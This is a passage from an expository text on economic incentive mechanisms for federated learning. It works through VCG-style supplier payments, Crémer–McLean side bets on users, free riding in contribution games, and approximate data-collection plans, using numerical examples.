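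If D claims 8 units instead of 4, the coordinator plans to take 8 from D and 1 from E, and D's payment rises to 32. Without a penalty, D could deliver its 4 real units and gain 20 instead of 4. The model would then be trained on only 5 units of data, and the surplus would fall from 40 to about 37.7. If D loses its whole payment whenever it falls short, the most it can gain from this lie is 0.

E would gain nothing by claiming 20 units, because the coordinator would still take only 5 and pay 24. Understating doesn't help either. If D claimed only 2 units, it would receive 8 for data that cost it 6, halving its gain.

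The penalty need not be enormous, but the coordinator must be able to tell when a supplier has delivered less than promised. This is difficult when the data never leave their owners. Cong and colleagues suggested that a real system would need special engineering, such as a sandbox, to measure the datasets, and left measuring quality as a separate problem. The penalty also falls on honest suppliers who fail by accident, such as a phone owner whose connection drops.

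### When the payments stay within the model's value

In the example with D and E, the suppliers receive 40 for a model worth 72. Cong and colleagues proved that PVCG never pays suppliers more than the model is worth if the data have "decreasing cross marginal returns", meaning that one supplier's data add less to the model's value when the others contribute more. Economists call such data substitutes.

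The three-supplier example has this property. A's and B's datasets each add 10 to the model's value when used alone but only 6 when added to the other. If the coordinator uses both, neither supplier can receive more than 6, because the coordinator could always use the other's dataset alone. The model is then worth 16, which is enough to cover two payments of at most 6. The actual payments are 5 each.

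With more suppliers, the value each one adds as they join one at a time sums to the full value of the model. Under decreasing cross marginal returns, each supplier adds at least as much when it joins as it would if it joined last, and its payment is at most what it would add if it joined last. The total payments therefore don't exceed the model's value.

The argument fails when datasets are useful only together. Suppose a model worth 12 needs data from both F and G, and supplying the data costs each of them 1. The surplus is 10, but it falls to 0 if either supplier is absent. Each supplier is owed the model's value minus the other's cost, 12 − 1 = 11, so the coordinator owes 22 for a model worth 12.

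*An Introduction to the Federated Learning Standard* (Zhang and Mao, 2021) describes a bank and an online retailer in the same city that hold different information about the same residents. The bank has their salaries and credit records, and the retailer has their shopping histories. Training a model across such records is called vertical federated learning. The two data sets are complements if only the bank knows who failed to repay a loan and only the retailer has the details that predict it, because neither can then build the model alone. Two banks in different regions, which hold the same kind of information about different people, are more likely to have data sets that are substitutes.

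The adjustment in PVCG can sometimes eliminate the coordinator's deficit. If the coordinator knows that neither F's nor G's cost can exceed 2, it can subtract 9 from each payment of 11. Each then receives 2, and neither would refuse. If the costs could be as high as 7, the coordinator could subtract only 4 from each payment and would owe 14 in total, 2 more than the model is worth.

Cong and colleagues turned this into an exact condition. It uses, for each supplier, the difference between the actual surplus and the surplus if that supplier had its highest possible cost and lowest possible capacity. An adjustment that satisfies every supplier and the budget exists only if these differences never add up to more than the actual surplus. If costs are at most 2, the differences for F and G are 1 each, and their total of 2 is well below the surplus of 10. If costs can be as high as 7, the differences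 are 6 each, and their total of 12 exceeds the surplus. A coordinator that already knows its suppliers well can therefore afford complementary data, because the suppliers have little private information to profit from.

### Two assumptions that leave no synergy

To prove that an adjustment always exists, the 2020 paper assumed decreasing cross marginal returns and superadditivity. Superadditivity means that a model trained on everyone's data is worth at least as much as the suppliers' separately trained models combined. Cong and colleagues assumed it because they expected joint production to bring synergies.

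The two assumptions together rule synergy out. Suppose that a model trained on no data is worth nothing, and let v(1), v(2) and v(1,2) be the values of models trained on supplier 1's data, supplier 2's data and both. Superadditivity requires

v(1,2) ≥ v(1) + v(2).

With decreasing cross marginal returns, supplier 2's data add no more to supplier 1's than they are worth alone, so

v(1,2) − v(1) ≤ v(2).

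Both can hold only if v(1,2) equals v(1) + v(2). Adding suppliers one at a time extends this to any number of suppliers, so the value of the joint model must equal the sum of the values of the separate models. The only reason to train together is then that copies are free.

The 2020 paper gave an example of a value function that was supposed to satisfy both superadditivity and decreasing cross marginal returns. In a simple form it is θ√(nT), where θ measures how much a user cares about the model, n is the number of suppliers and T is the total amount of data. Take two suppliers with 1 unit each and keep n at 2. The joint model is worth 2θ, less than the two separate models' total of about 2.83θ, so the function is not superadditive. If n is 1 when a supplier trains alone, the function is superadditive but does not have decreasing cross marginal returns. With amounts of 4 and 1, for example,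 the larger dataset is worth 2θ alone but adds about 2.16θ to the smaller one.

The mistake has little effect on the mechanism, because the budget proof does not depend on superadditivity. The 2024 version drops that assumption but still assumes decreasing cross marginal returns, and its proof adds suppliers one at a time, as above. The result now covers the three-supplier example, in which the value is not superadditive, but still excludes F and G.

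### Collecting the full value from users

The budget result assumes that the coordinator collects the model's full value. In the three-supplier example, with VCG charges on both sides, the coordinator collected 2 from X and Y, not the full 16. To close this gap, Cong and colleagues used a mechanism that Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean published in 1985 for a monopolist whose buyers have related values.

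Suppose two users each value a model at either 10 or 4, with equal probability, and their values match with probability 0.8. Each user knows only its own value. A user who reports 10 pays 10. A user who reports 4 pays 4, then pays a further 8 if the other user reports 10 or receives 2 if the other reports 4.

An honest user with a value of 4 breaks even on the bet on average, because it loses 8 with probability 0.2, when the other user reports 10, and wins 2 with probability 0.8, when the other user reports 4. For a user with a value of 10, the other user reports 10 with probability 0.8. If it claims a value of 4, it saves 6 on the price but loses an average of 0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × 2 = 6 on the bet, so it gains nothing by lying. Raising the stakes slightly to 8.4 and 2.1 would keep the bet fair for a low-value user and make the lie cost 0.3.

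Every user gets the model, and the coordinator collects an average of 7 per user, which is the full average value. With a single price and no bets, it could collect at most 5 per user, by charging 10 and excluding everyone with a value of 4.

The bets separate the two kinds of user because the two kinds have different expectations about what the other user will report. The bets must grow as that difference shrinks. If the values match with probability q, a user who reports 4 must pay 6q/(2q − 1) when the other reports 10, and receives 6(1 − q)/(2q − 1) when the other reports 4. At q = 0.51, the user pays 153 or receives 147. At q = 0.5, the values are independent and no bet can separate the two kinds.

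*Incentive Mechanisms for Federated Learning* (2021), a survey of these schemes, says that combining PVCG with Crémer–McLean maximises producer surplus. This is a fair description, since users as a group gain nothing on average. A bank that is both supplier and user profits only as a supplier. In the 2024 version, Cong and colleagues use this to argue that such a bank has no reason to distort its cost report to get a better deal as a user.

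### What the side bets ask of users and of the coordinator

One in five honest users who value the model at 4 pays 12 for it. Under quasi-linear utility, this counts as harmless because the bet is fair on average. A small hospital might not consider it harmless, especially if the match probability were 0.51 and the possible bill were 157.

PVCG also gives users a weaker guarantee than it gives suppliers. An honest supplier never loses, whatever the others report. A user is only guaranteed not to lose on average, given its own value and before it learns the other user's. Once the reports are in, a user facing a bill of 12 would rather give up the model, so the coordinator needs an enforceable contract and a user with enough money to pay.

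If the coordinator can't take more than 3 from a user beyond the model's value, the bet has to shrink to a loss of 3 or a win of 0.75. A high-value user who lies then loses only 2.25 on average. To keep high-value users honest, the coordinator has to cut their price from 10 to 6.25. Its average revenue then falls from 7 to about 5.1 per user, barely more than it could collect without bets.

The coordinator must also know the probabilities. Suppose it sets stakes of 8 and 2 for a match probability of 0.8, but the true figure is 0.7. An honest low-value user then expects to lose 1 and would stay out, while a high-value user expects to gain 1 by lying. If the true figure is 0.9, users still report honestly, and low-value users keep an extra 1 on average. A cautious coordinator would therefore want to underestimate the correlation and set larger stakes. Cong and colleagues refer to a 2015 paper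 by Michael Albert, Vincent Conitzer and Giuseppe Lopomo on the mechanism's robustness for a way to compute it.

Honest reporting is also only one of the possible outcomes. If each user expects the other to report 4 regardless of its true value, each does best to report 4 as well. Both then win their bets and pay 2 each, so the coordinator collects 4 in total, compared with an average of 14 from honest users. Two banks that talk to each other could reach this outcome fairly easily, and neither would want to change its report.

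The budget is also a problem, because the proof that supplier payments stay within the model's value assumes the coordinator collects that value every time, and the bets yield it only on average.

| Users' values | Chance | Value of the model | Coordinator collects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 0.4 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 and 4 | 0.2 | 14 | 22 |
| 4 and 4 | 0.4 | 8 | 4 |

If the suppliers are owed 6, the coordinator is short by 2 whenever both users have a value of 4. With a match probability of 0.51, both users would win 147 in that case, and the coordinator would have to pay them 286 in total.

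Cong and colleagues avoid this by also assuming identifiability, a condition on the probabilities from a 2008 paper by Grigory Kosenok and Sergei Severinov. When both conditions hold, the users' payments can match the value created in every case. The two users in this example can't satisfy both conditions. If their payments always added up to the value created (8, 14 or 20), neither kind of user could gain or lose on average. A coordinator that treated them alike would charge each user 4 when both reported 4. To break even, a low-value user would also have to pay 4 when the other reported 10. Reporting 4 would then always mean paying 4, so every high-value user would report 4. Treating the users differently wouldn't help, because the coordinator could assign their roles at random, which would treat them equally and keep the same averages.

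Full extraction also requires that users cannot get a similar model elsewhere. A rival coordinator could offer one for 4, with no bet. *Intelligent Agents for Auction-based Federated Learning* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) criticises much of the auction literature for assuming a single buyer of data, when several would compete in a real market. Those buyers would probably compete to sell their models too.

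### What the simulations tested

Both PVCG papers tested the calculations in small artificial economies. Neither test trained a federated model.

In 2020, Cong and colleagues trained ten small neural networks, one for each of ten suppliers, to find the adjustment payments, for which no general formula exists. Each network calculated its supplier's adjustment from the other parties' reports. The training penalised outcomes in which a supplier lost money or the coordinator paid out more than the model's value. The suppliers had random capacities between 0 and 5 and random costs per unit between 0 and 1. The model had two users, whose total value for it rose with the square root of the amount of data.

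The penalty fell to nearly zero after 40 iterations, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. The model's value had decreasing cross marginal returns, so plain VCG payments already met the supplier and budget constraints, and an adjustment of zero would have given a penalty of exactly zero from the start. Complementary data would have been a harder test, because the right adjustment isn't obvious there and may not exist.

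The 2020 paper also plotted the payment to one supplier while holding everyone else's reports fixed. The payment rose with the supplier's reported capacity. It stayed the same as the supplier's reported cost rose, then dropped to about zero past a threshold. The settings imply a threshold of 0.5, the cost of the nine other suppliers, because they had more than enough data to replace that supplier at that cost.

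Suppliers can't easily report a whole cost curve, so in the 2024 simulation Cong and colleagues let the coordinator learn the curves by asking repeatedly. In each round, the suppliers report what one more unit would cost them at the current amounts, and the coordinator measures what one more unit from each would add to revenue. It fits smooth curves to all the answers so far, uses the curves to calculate the best amounts, and moves towards those amounts. To calculate the VCG payments, the coordinator also needs the best plan without each supplier in turn. It can estimate these plans from the curves without running a separate series of rounds for each.

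The test economy had ten suppliers, with capacities from 1 to 10 and costs of κx², where x is the amount supplied and κ ranged from 1 to 10. The model's value was 500√T. Every answer contained 10% noise. After 50 rounds, the amounts supplied had settled close to the true optimum, and the payments were close to their correct values.

The formula that the paper prints for the true optimum contains an error. It gives supplier i's amount as

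x_i = max{C/κ_i, capacity_i}, with C = 500/(4√T).

C/κ_i is the amount at which the supplier's marginal cost equals the marginal value of data. A supplier can't provide more than its capacity, so the formula should take the smaller of the two numbers:

x_i = min{C/κ_i, capacity_i}.

With the printed formula, supplier 1 would have to provide about 14.4 units although it has only 1, and supplier 10 would provide all 10 of its expensive units. With the corrected formula, C is about 23, the first four suppliers provide all their units, supplier 5 provides 4.6 of its 5, and supplier 10 provides 2.3. The error is probably a misprint, because the paper reports that cheap suppliers reach their capacity and expensive ones stop where marginal cost meets marginal revenue, which fits the corrected formula.

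The simulation gives good reason to believe that the method can find the optimum despite noise when the model's value depends on a weighted sum of the suppliers' data. The method assumes such a sum, and the test economy used one. This assumption treats every supplier's data as interchangeable at a fixed rate, so the method would misjudge F and G, whose data are worth nothing unless combined.

The simulated suppliers also answered honestly, apart from the noise. In theory, suppliers stay truthful only if the fitted cost curves match the real ones at the chosen amounts and lie below them everywhere else. Cong and colleagues argue only that this is "most likely", because fitting a curve to noisy data tends to flatten it. Repeated questions can also weaken the incentive to be honest. A supplier's report can't influence what the others report in a sealed-bid auction, but over 50 rounds it can,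 if the others notice how the amounts change and adjust their answers. Honest answers are best only if the others don't react this way.

Measuring revenue would be far harder outside a simulation. In every round, the coordinator would have to find out how much more revenue slightly more data from each supplier would bring, and for a real model that could mean training and pricing many versions. *Faithful Edge Federated Learning* (2021) rejected using VCG payments directly in federated learning because they require too much computing and communication.

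### A version that aims at equal prices

In August 2020 the same group, now with a co-author from the Chinese online bank WeBank, proposed Fair-VCG, or FVCG. They designed it for fairness as well as surplus, truthfulness, participation and the budget, and in the simulation they measured fairness by how evenly the coordinator pays for each unit of data. The coordinator still chooses the plan with the largest surplus. The mechanism adds a further payment that rises with the amount of data a supplier offers, and neural networks learn the adjustments that balance unfairness against losses to suppliers and deficits.

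In a simulation with ten suppliers, the unfairness never reached zero. Eliminating it would require paying every supplier the same price per unit of data, which conflicts with the other requirements. When each supplier had 1 unit and their costs ran from 0.1 to 1, the six with the lowest costs received about 1.01 each, and the four that the coordinator turned down still received about 0.34 each. Paying rejected suppliers can put the coordinator over budget. When every supplier's cost was 0.8, the payments totaled about 6.65 for a model worth 6.25. The researchers put the probability of such cases below 1%.

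The 2024 version of *A VCG-based fair incentive mechanism for federated learning* replaced FVCG with a new account of PVCG. Cong and colleagues now argued that plain PVCG is fair enough. In the simulation, it paid all ten suppliers similar prices per unit because each was too small to move the price much. Suppliers with lower costs still made more profit per unit. Prices could differ more in a federation of three or four hospitals.

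### The IEEE guide and actual federations

The 2024 paper says that the federated learning community has built incentive compatibility, surplus maximisation, individual rationality and budget balance into a standard of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). For this it cites IEEE's white paper *Federated Machine Learning*, which describes itself as a possible basis for standards, laws and product ratings. WeBank began the standard project in 2018, according to Synced's *Dr Max Welling on Federated Learning and Bayesian Thinking* (2019). The resulting standard, which IEEE (2020) lists as active, is a guide to the architecture and application of federated machine learning. IEEE (2021) lists "economic viability" and "incentive mechanism" among the standard's keywords.

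Zhang and Mao describe how the guide judges economic viability. It uses five indices:

- the weighted share of participants that are willing to stay in the federation
- the budget surplus
- efficiency, meaning whether the outcome is Pareto efficient
- how much of their data the owners offer
- how evenly the coordinator pays for a unit of data

The claim in the 2024 paper is therefore largely right. Participation, the budget and efficiency each have an index, and the fairness index resembles the measure in FVCG. Truthfulness has no index. The nearest substitute, the amount of data offered, doesn't show whether suppliers are honest about their costs.

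Under the guide's version of Pareto efficiency, as Zhang and Mao give it, an outcome is efficient if no change could make one data owner better off without making another worse off. Users who aren't data owners don't count. If X and Y kept any of the model's value, the coordinator could charge them more and pass the money to the suppliers, so the outcome would be inefficient. Read literally, this definition favours charging users the full value they get from the model, as PVCG does, even when the charge changes neither the plan nor the surplus.

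The guide leaves the payment rule to the coordinator, so a federation can follow it without using PVCG or any other auction. VCG payments work commercially elsewhere. The 2024 paper's first example is Facebook, which adopted them in 2010 to sell advertising slots. But an advertising slot is a rival good, and Facebook can see whether it has delivered one.

VCG is now a standard option in federated learning research, and Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya list it among the common types of auction. No working federation is known to pay its suppliers through PVCG or FVCG, or to charge its users through Crémer–McLean side bets. Tang and colleagues give only one "possible example" of an open marketplace that auctions federated training, a system called Hierarchical Auctioning in Crowd-based Federated Learning.

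## Free riding and the difficulty of computing the optimum

In the auction that Cong and colleagues designed, the coordinator decides how much data to take from each supplier and pays for it. In the basic form of federated learning, there are no payments, and the participants, who both supply data and use the resulting model, decide for themselves how much to contribute. Economists call this a contribution game and look for its Nash equilibrium, a set of contributions where no participant can gain by changing only its own.

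### Why each partner stops too early

Let x_i be the amount of data partner i contributes, v_i(x) the value of the joint model to that partner, and c_i(x_i) its cost. Without payments, the partner's gain is v_i(x) − c_i(x_i). It adds data until one more unit is worth to it exactly what the unit costs:

∂v_i/∂x_i = c_i′(x_i).

Samuelson's condition for the largest surplus adds a term to the left side, the sum of ∂v_j/∂x_i over every other partner j. This term is positive if partner i's data help anyone else, but each partner ignores it and so contributes too little data. A payment equal to this term would correct the problem, and Alkarmi and colleagues adapt a payment rule that reaches the optimum in equilibrium.

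Suppose partners P and Q each value a model trained on T units of data at 12√T. Each unit costs 2 for P to collect and 3 for Q. One more unit is worth 6/√T to each partner, so P stops collecting at T = 9, when another unit would be worth only the 2 it costs. Q contributes nothing, because another unit would cost it 3 and be worth only 2 to it. One more unit is worth 12/√T to the two partners together, so their total surplus is highest when P collects 36 units.

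The surplus is 54 in equilibrium and 72 at the optimum. P won't collect the optimal 36 units unaided, because it would spend 72 on a model worth 72 to it, and Q would get the whole surplus. If Q paid P 27 to collect them, P would gain 27 and Q would gain 45, compared with 18 and 36 in equilibrium.

Free riding causes a greater loss of surplus in larger groups. If ten partners valued the model this way and P had the lowest cost, P would still collect 9 units and the others none. The optimum would be 900 units, and the equilibrium would produce only 19% of the maximum surplus.

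Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022), in *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*, proved the general result for partners who all draw on the same kind of data. If everyone receives the full joint model, only the partner with the lowest cost contributes, and it collects just what it would have collected alone. Their example is a law that makes developers of self-driving cars share their driving data. The developers would collect less, and their total would be no larger than the most that any one of them collected before the law.

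They also concluded that a problem too expensive for any one partner stays unsolved when partners share data. This is too strong when several partners have the same cost. Suppose a model trained on T units of data is worth 100 − 200/√T to each of four partners, or nothing if that is negative, and data cost 6.4 per unit. A partner training alone would do best to spend 40 on a model worth 20, so it would not train at all. But if the four share data and each collects about 1.56 units, each spends 10 and gets a model worth 20. A partner that stopped contributing would have a model worth only 7.6, which is less than its net gain of 10 from contributing, so no partner wants to stop. Contributing nothing is also an equilibrium, and the partners could easily get stuck there, because no one gains by being the only one to start.

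### Partners with different data

*One for One, or All for All* (Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2021) studies partners whose data differ. Each partner wants to reach a certain accuracy on its own task with as few samples as possible. A plan for how many samples each partner contributes is a "stable equilibrium" if every partner reaches its goal and none could cut its own contribution and still reach it. The price of stability is the total number of samples in the best equilibrium divided by the smallest total that meets every goal. A price of 1 means that the partners can reach that smallest total without anyone forcing them.

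Blum and colleagues showed that, with k partners, the price can be on the order of √k. One example is a hub with 100 outer partners. Suppose every partner, including the hub, needs 1 unit of useful data, and its own data count in full. The hub's data count for a tenth in each outer partner's task. An outer partner's data count for a tenth in the hub's task and for nothing in the other outer partners' tasks. The least total data that meets everyone's needs is 10 units, all collected by the hub.

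But the hub never needs more than 1 unit for itself. If it collects 1 unit or less, each outer partner has to collect at least 0.9. The outer partners' data then gives the hub at least 9 useful units, so it stops collecting. In the only equilibrium, each outer partner collects 1 unit, for a total of 100, which is ten times the total under the cheapest plan.

Some games have no stable equilibrium, for example when partners can collect only whole numbers of samples. Blum and colleagues also tested the standard federated averaging algorithm and found that it led to contributions far from any equilibrium. Many partners would have preferred to contribute between 1% and 25% as much as they did.

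### Model quality as the reward

Karimireddy and colleagues proposed a remedy for free riding that requires no payments. The coordinator announces in advance how good a model each partner will get for each amount of data. A partner that contributes no more than it would have collected alone gets a model as good as its own data could produce. For each further unit of data, the coordinator improves the partner's model by an amount worth slightly more than the unit costs to collect, until the partner has the full joint model.

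In the example, Q would collect 4 units on its own and get a model worth 24. Beyond that, each unit it adds raises the value of its model by just over 3, so it keeps adding data. P does the same, with its model's value rising by just over 2 per unit. They stop when P has contributed about 41.8 units and Q about 29.9, and both receive the full model. The coordinator never has to hand out a worse model, because the threat of doing so is enough to make both contribute.

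| Arrangement | P's data | Q's data | P's gain | Q's gain | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each trains alone | 9 | 4 | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Both get the full model | 9 | 0 | 18 | 36 | 54 |
| Quality depends on contribution | 41.8 | 29.9 | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Maximum surplus, no payments | 36 | 0 | 0 | 72 | 72 |

Karimireddy and colleagues designed a rule to collect as much data as partners would willingly provide. They proved that it leaves every partner exactly as well off as if that partner had trained alone, because all the gains from cooperating go into more data. The rule collects twice as much data as the optimum, but its surplus is lower than with free riding.

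They argued that the extra accuracy benefits the model's end consumers, and that collecting the most data probably leads to the greatest social welfare in the long run. This could be right if the consumers are outside the partnership. In the example, outsiders would have to gain at least 42 from the additional data to make up the shortfall from the maximum surplus. Even then, having Q collect data would be wasteful, because P could have collected the same amount for about 30 less.

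The rule assumes that the coordinator can verify costs. Karimireddy and colleagues designed another version for when it can't tell whether a partner's cost is high or low. This version gives high-cost partners a worse model, to keep low-cost partners from pretending to have high costs. Here the coordinator does carry out the threat, which loses surplus because a copy of the full model would cost almost nothing.

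The threat also has to be credible, but participants in ordinary federated learning could keep the copies they train. *Evaluating and Incentivizing Diverse Data Contributions in Collaborative Learning* (Huang, Karimireddy and Jordan, 2023) suggests hiding these copies with encryption or secure hardware, so that participants see only the final model.

*Federated Learning by Utility-Constrained Stochastic Aggregation for Improving Rational Participation* (Yashwanth, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent method, which uses model quality only to keep partners from leaving. Partners tell the server the lowest accuracy they would accept and how the joint model's accuracy on their own data varies with the weight their updates get in the average. The server then chooses weights that satisfy as many partners as it can. The method assumes honest reports and leaves out the partners' computing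 costs, so it can't determine how much each should contribute.

### Why unequal costs change the mix of data

Partners may also choose which kinds of data to collect. Huang and colleagues give the example of national cancer registries, each of which cares most about its own population. In their model, partners estimate a linear relationship together. Huang and colleagues call a set of contributions "efficient" if its proportions of each kind of data give the most information for a given number of samples. This is a statistical standard and doesn't include costs.

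The D-criterion, one of several ways statisticians turn information into a single score, measures the total volume of uncertainty about the model's parameters. Huang and colleagues proved that if all partners have the same cost per sample and use the D-criterion, their selfish choices produce the efficient proportions even though everyone gets the full model. With each of four other common criteria, selfish choices can produce inefficient proportions.

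The result does not hold when the partners' costs differ. Suppose two partners each study a separate factor, and m samples are worth ln m to the partner that collects them. Each partner stops collecting when the marginal value of a sample, 1/m, equals its cost per sample. If the costs are 0.01 and 0.02, the partners collect 100 and 50 samples, although equal proportions would be efficient.

In this case the "inefficient" proportions give the largest surplus. Neither partner's data help the other, so neither can free ride, and it makes sense to collect less of the more expensive data. If the two partners had access to the same data, the one with the higher cost would contribute nothing, like Q. That would also be the right division of work, but the other partner would collect too little.

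Huang and colleagues also propose a fix, which is to return a worse model to any partner that departs from the efficient proportions. The fix works only if no partner would rather train alone than follow the target. That condition fails for the two partners with separate factors, because neither gains anything from the other's data. When the fix does work, it can reduce surplus to get statistically better proportions.

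### Accuracy targets, Alice and Bob

Procaccia and colleagues model partners whose data distributions differ. Each partner's target is for the joint model to have an error rate of at most ε on that partner's data, with probability at least 1 − δ. A partner gets a value of 1 if its target is met and 0 otherwise. Partners pay a fixed cost per labelled example, and each could afford to meet its target alone.

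Suppose Alice and Bob each have two types of case. A small fraction, 2ε, of Alice's cases are type 2 and the rest are type 1. Bob's proportions are reversed. A model that gets either type wrong misses both partners' targets, so the training data must include at least one example of each type.

Suppose ε is 0.01, the required probability is 95%, and each example costs 0.005. If Alice and Bob contribute one example each, the chance of getting both types is at least 0.98², or about 96%, so two examples are enough. If Bob contributes nothing, Alice needs 149 examples to have at least a 95% chance of finding one of type 2. This costs 0.745, and she would rather bear that cost than miss her target. Bob then has what he needs without contributing. Neither gains by changing their own contribution, so this is an equilibrium. Its total cost is 0.745, compared with 0.01 if each contributed one example.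 The number of examples Alice needs grows in proportion to 1/ε.

Each partner contributing one example is also an equilibrium, since a partner that dropped out would miss its target. The coordinator might therefore guide the partners towards the better outcome. *Incentive-Aware Federated Averaging with Performance Guarantees under Strategic Participation* (2026) presents an algorithm that does this for a class of contribution games, converging to the equilibrium with the highest social welfare.

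Even the best equilibrium can require a lot of data. In another example from Procaccia and colleagues, Alice has many equally common types of case, and either all are negative or exactly one is positive. Bob's data contain a rare telltale case, which is positive only if one of Alice's types is. Bob meets his own target even if the model gets the telltale case wrong, so he contributes nothing in any equilibrium. As a result, Alice needs examples of every type.

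The plan with the fewest total examples has Bob contribute enough to include the case that is informative about Alice's types. If that case is negative, all of Alice's types are negative. If it is positive, she needs only enough examples to include the one positive type. As ε shrinks and the number of types rises, the price of stability grows without limit.

But it grows slowly, in proportion to log(1/ε). With a required probability of 95% and the same cost for every example, the price is only about 1.9 for a million types. The loss from bad coordination in the two-type example is much larger, about 75 times the minimum cost.

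With three partners, there may also be no equilibrium in which each contributes a fixed amount. Suppose one example from partner 1 is enough for partners 1 and 3, one from partner 2 is enough for 2 and 1, and one from partner 3 is enough for 3 and 2. If partner 1 contributes, partner 2 still needs an example and adds its own. Partner 1 can then stop, which leaves partner 3 without enough. Partner 3 adds an example, partner 2 stops, and partner 1 has to contribute again. An equilibrium exists if partners can choose their amounts at random, but then they will sometimes collect too much or too little.

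### Finding the cheapest plan

A coordinator could avoid these outcomes by telling each partner how much to contribute. Procaccia and colleagues first suppose that the coordinator knows every partner's data distribution and cost and can enforce its plan. It must still find the plan that meets every target at the lowest cost.

They prove that even deciding whether a given number of examples is enough is NP-hard, so a method that always answered quickly would also quickly solve a large family of problems for which no one knows a fast method. One is set cover, the task of finding the fewest sets that together contain every item on a list. In the proof, each training example rules out some wrong models, and a sufficient training set has to rule out all of them.

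The proof needs only one partner, but it sets the required probability so low that a single lucky draw of examples can meet it. If the target were 95%, a coordinator that knew the distributions could simulate many draws to estimate whether a plan would work. With many partners, it would still have to search for the cheapest combination, which is also a covering problem.

Procaccia and colleagues therefore settle for an approximation. Suppose the coordinator must tell two candidate models apart, and the chance that a single example does so is 0.1 if it comes from Alice and 0.3 if it comes from Bob. With a examples from Alice and b from Bob, the chance that none does so is 0.9^a × 0.7^b. Requiring this to be at most 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

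0.105a + 0.357b ≥ 3.00.

This constraint is linear in a and b. Writing one for every relevant pair of candidate models produces a linear program, which computers can solve quickly.

The plan has to collect extra data so that all the comparisons succeed together. With a finite number |H| of candidate models, its cost is at most 1 + log|H|/log(1/δ) times the minimum. This factor is about 2.3 with 50 candidates and a required probability of 95% (δ = 0.05).

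In a test on handwritten characters, the plan used 1.67 times the minimum number of examples with 5 candidates, and 3.2 to 4.2 times the minimum with 10 to 50 candidates. The higher ratios exceed the guarantee for a 95% target, so the test probably used a lower target or so few examples that rounding mattered. For infinitely many candidates, the guarantee also worsens with the square of the model class's complexity, so it is too loose to be useful for a large neural network.

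A factor of four in cost can turn a surplus into a loss. If two partners could meet their targets at a total cost of 0.6, the surplus would be 1.4, but at four times that cost it would be −0.4. The coordinator could prevent a loss by having each partner collect what it would need alone, at a cost of less than 1 each, but this might eliminate most of the gains from cooperation.

### Why an approximate plan spoils VCG payments

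When partners' data distributions are private, the coordinator has to ask partners to report them. A partner might misreport its distribution to get a smaller share of the work. VCG payments tie each partner's gain to the total surplus, so they would prevent misreporting if the coordinator could find the cheapest plan.

When the algorithm only approximates the optimal plan, an honest report may not lead to the best plan it could produce. Suppose Alice's honest report leads to a plan that costs 0.8, and a slightly false one leads to a plan that costs 0.3 and still meets both targets. The false report raises the surplus by 0.5, and Alice receives the whole gain through her VCG payment. This lie does no harm, but every partner now has a reason to guess how the algorithm will react, and if several submit false reports at once, the plan may miss someone's target.

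### Pay what you contribute

Procaccia and colleagues propose paying each partner exactly what its examples cost, plus a constant C_i that doesn't depend on its report. If the coordinator asks for m_i examples at a cost of c_i each, the partner receives c_i·m_i + C_i. Its gain is 1 + C_i if it meets its target and C_i if it does not, however many examples it collects. An honest report guarantees that it meets its target, so it can't gain more by lying.

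The guarantee is weak in one respect, because a partner loses nothing by exaggerating. If Alice claims to have rare types of case that she doesn't have, the coordinator may ask for more examples, but Alice gets her money back and her gain stays the same. Whoever funds the project pays for the extra data and has to hope that partners will be honest even though honesty makes no difference to them.

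There is little room to fix this with more elaborate payments. The approximate plan usually collects more data than necessary, so two plans that differ by one example can both meet every target, and a partner may be able to switch between them by changing its report. The partner would lie to be asked for the extra example if the payment for it were higher than its cost, and would lie to avoid it if the payment were lower. The payment must therefore rise by exactly the cost of the example. Procaccia and colleagues proved this for two partners who each contribute a large amount of data, and for payments that depend on a partner's report only through the plan.

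The rule also assumes that the coordinator knows the cost per example. Procaccia and colleagues think this is reasonable when there is a fixed labelling price, a contract or metered computing. It is less reasonable for a hospital's privacy risk, which no one can meter. If costs were private, partners could overstate them, as A did under reimbursement in the three-supplier example. As in PVCG, the coordinator must also be able to check what partners deliver, which may require audits or cryptographic proofs.

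When C_i is zero, the coordinator funds all the payments, and Procaccia and colleagues accept that some outside money or cost sharing is unavoidable. A negative C_i works as a joining fee. Alice and Bob would each pay up to 0.745 to avoid training alone, so they would accept a fee of 0.005 each, which covers the 0.01 cost of their two examples.

In general, however, the most a partner will pay depends on its data distribution, which is private. As with the joining fees for X and Y, the coordinator has to set a fee low enough that even the partner with the least to gain will join, which here is one that might have found it easy to train alone. Fees this low may not cover the cost.

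### When the cheapest plan has the largest surplus

Procaccia and colleagues look for the lowest-cost plan that meets every target, and in their model this plan also maximises surplus. If a plan left one partner short of its target, the coordinator could add all the data that partner would have needed alone. This would cost less than 1, and it would raise total value by at least 1 because the model assumes that more data never lowers any partner's value. A plan that maximises surplus therefore meets every target. With k partners, every such plan has a total value of k, so the one with the lowest cost has the largest surplus.

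The cheapest plan that meets every partner's target does not maximize surplus if one of those targets costs more to meet than it is worth. Suppose a third partner joins Alice and Bob, and meeting its target is worth 1 but would take an additional 1.5 in data. Letting the third partner miss its target would raise the surplus by 0.5.

The cheapest plan can also differ from the best one when value rises gradually with accuracy. Procaccia and colleagues argue that their targets can represent this case too, because each partner stops where its marginal benefit equals its marginal cost, and its target can be set at that point. But this is the point each partner would choose by itself, and the group as a whole can do better. In the example with P and Q, P's target would be a model trained on 9 units and Q's a model trained on 4, so the cheapest plan that meets both targets is for P to collect 9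 units. This is the free-riding equilibrium, with a surplus of 54 rather than the maximum of 72.

Finally, the argument fails if a new participant makes the model worse, as can happen when partners' data differ. In the linear model of Li, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Social Welfare Maximization for Federated Learning with Network Effects*, the error with K datasets of equal size is

N/K + (1 − 1/K)·H,

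where N is the error that noise would cause in one participant's model and H measures how much the participants' data differ. If N is 1 and H is 2, the error is 1 with one participant, 1.5 with two and 1.9 with ten. Adding a dataset then lowers the surplus even if the dataset is free.

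## When data quality is private

The VCG proof works because each party's private information affects only that party. If A's cost turns out to be 2 instead of 4, A gains, and X and Y still get the same model. But if A's labels are wrong, A loses nothing, and the model is worth less to X and Y. Economists call values interdependent when one party's valuation depends on something another party knows.

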